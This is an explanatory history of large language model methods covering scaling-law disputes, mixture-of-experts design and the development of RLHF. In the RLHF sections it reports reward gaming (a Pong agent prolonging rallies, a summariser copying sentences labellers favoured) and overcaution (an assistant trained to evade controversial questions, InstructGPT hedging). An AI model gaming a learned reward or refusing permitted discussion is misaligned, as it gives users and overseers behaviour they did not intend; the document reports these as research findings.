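Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They estimated how the best model size grows with compute in three ways. Tracking which model had the lowest error at each level of compute gave an exponent of 0.50. Finding the best of many model sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49, and fitting a formula like Rosenfeld's gave 0.46. All three are well below Kaplan's 0.73, and they mean that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

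The gap between the two rules widens as budgets grow:

| Increase in compute | Parameters (OpenAI) | Tokens (OpenAI) | Parameters (DeepMind) | Tokens (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.4× | 1.9× | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 29× | 3.5× | 10× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 155× | 6.5× | 32× | 32× |

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and now has a thousand times more compute. OpenAI's rule gives a model with 155 billion parameters trained on about 130 billion tokens, while DeepMind's gives one with 32 billion parameters trained on about 630 billion tokens.

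Developers had mostly been making models larger rather than training them on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues list five large models, including GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, none of which was trained on more than 300 billion tokens. One of the five, DeepMind's own Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. To test their result, they used about the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

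Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and took about a quarter of the computation to run. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On another collection of 62 varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a slightly different training algorithm and mix of data, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs at large scale. Still, the margin was wide, and their smaller experiments had predicted that Chinchilla would do better.

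### Why OpenAI's exponents were wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its models, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's method, without a later adjustment that had brought OpenAI's exponent down from 0.88 to 0.73. They then changed one thing at a time:

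| Method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's original method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the schedule, and tune the learning rate and batch size for each model size | 0.50 |

The output layer, which turns the network's final vector into a probability for every token, accounts for only about a tenth of the compute in the largest of these models but most of it in the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. That was longer than the ideal length of the entire run for some of the small models, so those models seemed to need more data than they really did. DeepMind had suspected the learning-rate schedule, but matching it to each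 run made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. In one of its small models, with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, the table has about 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network about 0.4 million. In a model as large as GPT-3, the table is well under 1% of the total. When Pearce and Song applied DeepMind's formula to models of the sizes Kaplan had used and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

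The two studies differ on how much of the error came from counting, but both support DeepMind's exponent over OpenAI's and find that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause. The mistakes they identify distort results for small models most. Many of Kaplan's models had under 100 million parameters, and a small error in the slope at that size becomes a large one when a developer extrapolates a thousandfold.

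### What has changed since Chinchilla

DeepMind's paper also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) asked why fitting the formula had given a lower exponent than DeepMind's other two methods. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's graphs, repeated the fit, and got an exponent of 0.51 instead of about 0.46. At Chinchilla's budget, DeepMind's fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used.

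One clue was that DeepMind had reported its exponent as lying between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too soon because the team had averaged the errors of its fit instead of adding them up. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, later automatically extracted the data from the same graph and reproduced the correction to this range.

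The corrected formula, for N parameters and D tokens, is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it shows what was wrong with Gopher. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, Gopher's limited size adds 0.050 to the error and its limited data adds 0.132, for a total of 0.182 above the minimum. For Chinchilla the figures are 0.081 and 0.075, for a total of 0.157. Gopher had spent most of its budget on the smaller of its two problems.

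The formula also helps explain why developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's ratio minimises training compute, but a company also has to pay to run the model for its users, and that cost grows with the number of parameters. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could match its error if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but processing each token for users would take half as much. At two operations per parameter per token, the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Microsoft trained its 2026 model on more than 800 tokens for each parameter the model uses at a time, although the comparison is loose because DeepMind's ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

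The best ratio of model size to training tokens also depends on the quality of the data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek found in 2024 that higher-quality data favours larger models trained on fewer tokens.

Recent work has focused on how far developers can trust such fits. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines fits to small test runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If D is always 20 × N, the size term and the data term both shrink as N grows, at rates set by their exponents. Those exponents are nearly equal (0.348 and 0.366), so the fit can barely separate the two terms' contributions to the error. The variance of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the exponents. A developer that uses the 20-to-1 ratio in all its tests therefore learns little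 about what would happen at 800 to 1.

Researchers also disagree about methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work from the same year on systematic biases in DeepMind's fixed-budget method, as well as a project called Delphi that extrapolated 300 times beyond its data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no accepted explanation of why error follows a power law, so confidence in the next extrapolation rests mainly on the success of earlier ones.

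Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because developers usually measure it by the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, fitted S-shaped curves to experiments that took over 400,000 hours of processor time. They predicted one run's performance at 100,000 hours from the early part of the run. Some changes to the training method raised the level at which the curve flattened, while others only helped the model reach that level sooner. The method that performs best in a short test may therefore not perform best in a long one, much as Bell Labs had warned about systems that read digits.

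### Why didn't Baidu build GPT-3?

MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, a speaker biography of one of the Baidu researchers, credits him with discovering scaling laws two years before OpenAI. This is fair if "discovering" means publishing power laws for neural language models. But Bell Labs had used power laws to predict neural networks' error long before, and OpenAI first published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a language model's size and its data.

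Baidu's laboratory had different aims from OpenAI's. Its director, Adam Coates, told Y Combinator (2017) that it focused on technologies that would affect at least 100 million people, and he talked at length about speech. Diamos recalls in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer* that one of the laboratory's projects was to improve voice search. Voice search was a product, while a program that continued any text had no obvious customers in 2017. A team with a product like voice search would use a scaling curve mainly to work out how much more data and computing power to buy.

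Baidu's results also made language look unpromising. Of the four tasks, language improved most slowly with more data, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to get much better. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), projected that language would need the most additional data of the areas it covered. OpenAI's slope was just as shallow, but OpenAI had seen GPT-2 begin to translate and answer questions without training for those tasks, so it had reason to think that a small drop in prediction error could bring useful new abilities. Baidu couldn't have learned this from the power law alone. This evidence was probably the most important difference between the two companies, though neither has published enough about its decisions to be sure.

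Baidu's methods were a further obstacle. Its language experiments, which came six months before the first GPT, still used the slower recurrent networks, and the team reported that it ran out of computing power on its largest datasets.

Some of Baidu's experience may have reached OpenAI anyway. Dario Amodei worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory before joining OpenAI, and was the first-named author of a speech recognition paper that Hestness and colleagues cite as an early example of power-law gains from more data. Kaplan's paper credits him with guidance throughout the project, and Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people see him as the pioneer of GPT-3. Baidu later built large language models too, including ERNIE 3.0, which the newsletter Import AI (2022) describes as trained to draw on an external source of knowledge as well as ordinary text.

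## Where did mixture-of-experts models come from?

Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto published the mixture-of-experts idea in 1991 as a way to make small networks learn faster. Google adapted it to save computation in 2017 and built it into the transformer in 2020. From 2024, DeepSeek refined the design with many small experts and a new way of dividing work among them. Mistral AI, a French company, added little to the design but gave outsiders a strong model that used it.

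### How routing works

Where a layer of an ordinary, or "dense", transformer has one small neural network after attention, a mixture-of-experts layer has many. To choose among them, the router holds a vector of parameters for every expert. Suppose there are four experts, A to D, and each token goes to two:

1. The router calculates the dot product of the token's vector with each expert's vector. Say the scores are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.5 for C and −1.0 for D.
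2. It keeps the two highest scores, those of A and B.
3. Softmax turns these two scores into weights, 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.
4. A and B process the token. If A's output is (10, 0) and B's is (0, 10), the layer's output is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10), or (7.3, 2.7).

In general, for n experts,

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for token x, and Gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router didn't choose. The computer can skip those experts. A developer could add a hundred more, and each token would still go through two. The model would have far more parameters but would cost hardly any more to run per token.

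DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of its 61 layers are mixture-of-experts layers. Each has 256 experts, of which the router chooses eight, plus one shared expert that processes every token. An expert has about 44 million parameters, which gives the following totals:

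| | In the model | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in each layer | 257 | 9 |
| Parameters in experts, over 58 layers | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Parameters in attention and everything else | 15 billion | 14 billion |
| All parameters | 671 billion | 37 billion |

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-eighteenth of what a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed.

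The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because any token might need any expert. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. It also limited each token to experts on four of those machines, since moving tokens between machines takes time.

### Why a few experts take most of the work

Without some correction, the router sends most tokens to the same few experts. The experts start out random, and some happen to be slightly better than others. The router learns to choose those more often, so they get more training and improve, which leads the router to choose them even more. The other experts stay almost untrained, and the chips that hold them sit idle.

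Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, measured the effect of uneven expert use in a Google model with 256 experts. With no correction, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. When they added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, the busiest expert received 1.14 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6. Much of the later work on these models concerns how to balance the load across experts without making the model worse at predicting text.

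### A way to learn faster

Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan at MIT, and Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. They wanted to speed up learning, not save computation. A single network learns slowly when it has to do several different things, because adjusting it for one task disturbs what it has learned for another. They proposed using several small networks and a gating network, now usually called a router, that learns which of them should handle each case.

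Earlier versions of the idea compared the right answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs. Whenever one expert changed, all the others had to adjust, and the system ended up using many experts for each case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's own output with the right answer, and the gating network increased the weight of any expert that did better than the weighted average. The system then tended to settle on one expert per case.

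They tested whether it could distinguish four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures and ordinary networks of similar size both classified 90% of the vowels from new speakers correctly, but a mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the training data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network. All but two or three experts dropped out of use during training. This did no harm in such a small system, but Google later had to correct the same tendency.

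Jacobs and Hinton first presented the idea at a summer school in Pittsburgh in 1988. The paper also credits a 1989 system by John Hampshire and Alex Waibel for tasks whose division into parts is known in advance. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (1991), Jordan and Jacobs extended the design to split cases repeatedly into smaller groups.

In all of this work, the mixture was the whole model. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, made it a layer that could be stacked inside a larger network. They did the work at Google, and David Eigen was also at New York University. On images of handwritten digits shifted by a few pixels, the first layer divided the images among its experts by the digit's position, and the second layer divided them by which digit it was. On new images, however, the stacked mixture was less accurate than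 a network with one expert in its second layer at two of the four sizes they tried.

Eigen and colleagues still ran every expert on every input. They wrote that using only the top few was the necessary next step, and cited a 2003 method by Ronan Collobert and others for doing this in a single layer. So Google invented neither the mixture nor the idea of running only part of it.

### Google makes it save computation

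Shazeer and colleagues took that next step in January 2017, five months before Google published the transformer. Six of the seven researchers, including Hinton, were at Google Brain, and the seventh, Krzysztof Maziarz, was at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. They placed a layer of up to 131,072 experts between two recurrent layers and had the router choose a few of them for each word.

Google's researchers blamed the failure of earlier attempts largely on hardware. Chips are efficient only when they apply the same parameters to many examples together, and routing splits the examples among experts. If each token goes to 4 of 256 experts, a batch of 1,024 tokens leaves each expert with about 16. The researchers therefore pooled the batches from many machines, so that with 16 machines each expert would process about 256 tokens together.

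The results were much better than those of 2013. On a standard test of predicting news text, the best earlier model had a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes through the data. A mixture with 4.3 billion parameters reached 34.1 with 6% of the arithmetic per word, and another that used about as much arithmetic as the earlier model reached 28.0. The first mixture saved less chip time than arithmetic, since it needed about 13% of the earlier model's chip-hours. In translation from English to French, a mixture used 40% of the arithmetic of Google's existing system and scored 1.3 BLEU points higher.

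With a training set of 100 billion words, adding experts lowered perplexity up to 65,536 experts. At that size, perplexity was 39% lower than that of a network with no experts that used a similar amount of computation. It rose again at 131,072 experts.

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) moved the design into the transformer by replacing the small network in every other layer with a set of experts, two of which process each token. They also wrote software that automatically divides such a model among thousands of chips. Their largest model, which translated 100 languages into English, had 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. Training it took four days and used a total of 22 years of processor time. Their best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters, used 235.5 years and translated less well.

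The 2017 team had suspected that a router must compare at least two experts per token to learn. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) found in *Switch Transformers* that one was enough. In a test with 128 experts per layer, their best one-expert model reached a given quality in 62.8 hours, compared with 68.7 hours for the best two-expert model. The speedup over dense models was much larger, with Google's mixtures training up to seven times as fast on the same computing resources. The largest mixtures, with up to a trillion parameters, trained four times as fast as the 11-billion-parameter T5.

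Fedus and colleagues also simplified the penalty for uneven use to

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two experts and an even split, the penalty is α × 2 × (0.25 + 0.25), or α. If one expert gets 90% of the tokens and of the probability, it is α × 2 × (0.81 + 0.01), or 1.64α. Training therefore pushes the router towards an even split.

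Google then compared the design directly with GPT-3. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained *GLaM*, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters that did better than GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks. It used half as much computation to run and a third of the energy to train, although the energy figure also depends on the chips used.

Google has a strong claim to having made mixture-of-experts models work, including at large scale. Noam Shazeer worked there on the 2017 mixture-of-experts layer, GShard and Switch Transformers, as well as the transformer itself. But many of the best-known models of 2022 and 2023 were still dense, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 2. In the Switch Transformers paper, Fedus and colleagues had named the obstacles to adoption as complexity, communication overhead between chips, and unstable training.

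### Mistral's open model and DeepSeek's small experts

Mistral contributed mainly to the adoption of mixture-of-experts models. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, which the company released for anyone to download, modify and use commercially. The model has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and sends each token to two of them, as GShard did. Because the experts share the attention layers, it has about 47 billion parameters rather than the 56 billion implied by its name, and it uses 13 billion for each token. It clearly outperformed Llama 2, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and languages other than English.

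DeepSeek changed the design of the experts. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that with only 8 or 16 experts, each has to handle unrelated material, and several learn the same common knowledge. They split each expert into smaller ones and used proportionally more of them, without increasing computation. Splitting each of 16 experts into four, for example, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 (choosing 2 of 16) to about 4.4 billion (choosing 8 of 64). They also set aside one or more shared experts to process every token, so that the rest needn't duplicate common knowledge.

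With about 2 billion parameters, DeepSeek's design matched a GShard-style model whose experts were 1.5 times as large. It also came very close to a dense model of similar total size that took nearly six times as much computation, so leaving most experts idle seemed to do little harm at this scale. A version with 16 billion parameters used 40% as much computation as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter dense model, which was trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, and performed about as well overall. It was better at trivia questions (64.8% correct against 59.7%) and worse at MMLU exam questions (45.0% against 48.2%).

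An earlier form of shared experts appeared in Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), where each token goes through one fixed expert and one that the router chooses. Dai and colleagues credit Microsoft with the prototype, as does *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024). Small experts seem to be the more original of DeepSeek's two changes.

### Balancing without a penalty

The penalty for uneven use sometimes pushes the router away from the expert that would predict best. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), from DeepSeek and Peking University, replaced the penalty with a bias, a number added to each expert's score. After every training step, the bias goes down by a small fixed amount, such as 0.001, if the expert received too many tokens and up by the same amount if it received too few.

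In the earlier example, the scores were 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C. If B receives too many tokens for 300 steps and C too few, B's adjusted score falls to 0.7 and C's rises to 0.8, so the token now goes to A and C. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weights for combining their outputs still come from the original scores.

In a model with 1 billion parameters, the bias method lowered perplexity slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50, and balanced the work much better. On average, the busiest expert in a layer was 4% above its fair share, down from 72%. Wang and colleagues rejected an alternative in which each expert takes a fixed number of tokens. That guarantees balance, but the choice of expert for one token depends on later tokens, so it can reveal the words the model is supposed to predict.

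DeepSeek repeated the comparison with a 229-billion-parameter model before training V3. The bias method raised the score on a school mathematics test from 70.7% to 74.5% and on a programming test from 40.2% to 46.3%, but lowered the MMLU score from 68.3% to 67.2%.

DeepSeek's useful discovery was probably that balance within each text is unnecessary, and removing the penalty may not itself have helped. DeepSeek's usual penalty pushes the experts toward balance within each text, while the bias balances them over a whole batch of texts, so a text about law can rely heavily on a few experts. When DeepSeek tried a penalty that also applied to whole batches, it did exactly as well as the bias. In 1-billion-parameter models, both gave a prediction error of 2.253, against 2.258 with the usual penalty. V3 also kept a very weak version of the old penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a text,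 so the usual description of its balancing as "auxiliary-loss-free" is not quite accurate.

The finished model used about an eleventh as many active parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, but did better on most of DeepSeek's tests. It scored 87.1% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for Llama 3.1, and 61.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 49.0%. The two models had different training data, so the difference in scores can't be attributed entirely to the design. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

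### Who uses the design in 2026

Most of the largest models with downloadable parameters are now mixtures, and they use a smaller share of their parameters than Mixtral did:

| Model | Year of release | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
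| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

The K2-Horizon figures are for the version released in September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of downloadable models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral's newest large model has a trillion parameters. It is probably a mixture-of-experts model too, since its predecessor was one and a dense model of that size would be very expensive to run.

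Other developers, including Moonshot and Microsoft, have adopted DeepSeek's preference for many small experts. DeepSeek's balancing method has not displaced the older one. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (October 2026) still describes the added penalty as a standard remedy and presents DeepSeek's bias as an alternative.

Less is known about closed models. Google confirmed in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture-of-experts transformer. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the design of its flagship models, but the two gpt-oss models it released for download in 2025 use mixture-of-experts. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the design of its Claude models. The method saves enough computation that both companies probably use some version of it in their strongest models. Published sources don't show whether either company has improved on Google's and DeepSeek's versions.

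## Who developed training from human feedback?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in June 2017 and applied it to simulated robots and video games. They built on work by university groups in Texas, France and Germany. OpenAI then spent nearly five years adapting the method to language models, producing InstructGPT in 2022. Google, Anthropic, Stanford and an open collaboration called BigScience developed related methods, some of which replace parts of RLHF.

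### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF is useful when people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for producing one. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The developer usually starts with a pretrained model already fine-tuned on good examples, and adds a penalty for drifting too far from that model.

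The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number for each answer instead of a probability for every token. To connect these numbers to people's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

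Suppose the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. The formula then puts the probability that the person picks A at 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. The reward model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training raises the reward of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other, with a bigger adjustment when the choice was unexpected. Only the difference between the rewards matters, as with chess ratings, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%.

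The drift penalty is necessary because a reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. Without it, the language model can find strange answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore train it on an adjusted reward,

R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, p_old is the probability that the original model gives to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take an answer with a reward of 1.5, and let β be 0.1. If training has made the answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.3 and the model receives 1.2. If training has made it a million times as likely, the model receives only 0.12. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty also discourages the model from giving the same kind of answer every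 time.

### Forerunners in Texas, France and Germany

In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin let people train a program by signalling approval or disapproval as they watched it act. Others had already used such signals directly as rewards. Their program, described in *TAMER* (2008), instead learned to predict the trainer's signals and chose the action with the highest predicted approval, so it could continue after the trainer left. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to the method, names TAMER as one of the first systems with an approach similar to modern RLHF.

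Their program learned Tetris quickly but not very well. It cleared an average of 66 lines in its third game, while the best of the programs that learned without a trainer cleared five. After thousands of games, however, some of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

Two groups replaced approval signals with comparisons in 2011, at the same European conference. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, from Marburg and Darmstadt, presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, from Université Paris-Sud, presented *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. The German group objected that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. Researchers planning cancer treatments, for example, had given a patient's death a reward of −60. The German group's program learned to rank the possible actions in each situation, while the French group's learned to rank whole courses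 of behaviour.

The French group was interested in swarms of robots. An expert can't easily write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can often tell which of two attempts by the swarm went better. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the program demonstrates a new behaviour, the expert compares it with the best one so far, and the program updates its estimate of what the expert wants. A couple of dozen comparisons were enough for two small simulated problems, one of them planning cancer treatment.

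### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Three researchers at OpenAI and three at DeepMind wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They acknowledge that they follow the same basic approach as the French group, and describe their main contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks and much more complex behaviour. They showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long rather than whole attempts, and each comparison took three to five seconds. They asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores.

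They first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robot tasks, the program needed only 700 comparisons per task to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, but it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in a driving game, because people rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking other cars.

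They then tried behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour.

The experiments also showed how a learned reward can go wrong. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

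Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. The French and German groups could have afforded that, so money probably doesn't explain why OpenAI and DeepMind took this step first.

### OpenAI moves the method to language

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method at OpenAI to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The researchers taught the model to write in a cheerful style using 5,000 comparisons, each a choice among four continuations of a passage, and did the same for a descriptive style. People preferred the results to the original model's text at least 86% of the time.

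Training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The hired labellers preferred these copies to summaries that people had written, perhaps because copying avoids factual mistakes and is quick to check. The model had learned to write what the labellers preferred, which was not what the researchers wanted. On one of the two summary datasets, the researchers agreed with the labellers on only 46% of the four-way choices, and with each other on about 60%.

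Other researchers trained models on human judgments of text before OpenAI or at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier experiments with human feedback in translation and dialogue, and a concurrent project by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who learned a reward for summaries from human ratings. Ziegler and colleagues also credit the drift penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory. OpenAI's addition was to use a large pretrained language model both to generate the text and as the starting point for the reward model.

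Stiennon and colleagues improved the summaries partly by working more closely with the labellers. They gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Agreement rose to 77% on choices between two summaries. The researchers also used larger models and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers then preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their results by about five percentage points.

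InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 requests used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the contractors could produce many comparisons with little work.

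People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which is the same size as GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and in 71% when GPT-3 was also given examples of good answers. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

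These results mostly measure how well a model follows instructions, and this training doesn't give a small model the knowledge of a large one. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several standard language tests, although the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in more pretraining text. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the model reflects the preferences of a particular group rather than human values in general. They suspected that the model hedged too much because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

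### Instruction tuning at Google and BigScience

Some of InstructGPT's improvement came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. In autumn 2021, Google and BigScience had already published a related method, instruction tuning, which needed no new human judgments. Developers take existing datasets for tasks such as translation or answering questions, rewrite each task as a plain instruction, and fine-tune a model on all of them so that it can also follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on.

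In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google fine-tuned FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters, to follow written instructions, using 62 datasets and ten instruction templates for each. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, they left out every dataset of a given type, trained on the rest, and tested on the omitted type. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The same training without written instructions worked much worse. The method also needed a large model, since it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

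BigScience released T0 a month later. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), 36 people from 24 institutions wrote its instructions. The team trained T0 from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. T0 wasn't much larger than the models that instruction tuning had harmed at Google, so size alone may not explain the harm. T0 was also a different kind of transformer from those models and was trained on a different set of instructions.

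Instruction tuning is hard to credit to a single organization. The BigScience team describes Google's project as concurrent, and both groups cite earlier 2021 work by Swaroop Mishra and colleagues, who trained a model on written instructions for 61 narrow tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues compared this approach with their own by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the Google and BigScience collections. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT to the Google version 78% of the time and to the BigScience version 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which the public datasets cover well, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test favoured OpenAI because it used requests from the company's own customers, but a commercial product had to handle those requests.

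### Anthropic's written principles

Anthropic had trained an assistant on human feedback and found that it often refused to discuss controversial questions. The people who compared its answers had rewarded evasion whenever a request looked harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgments about harm with judgments by a language model, based on a list of written principles, or "constitution".

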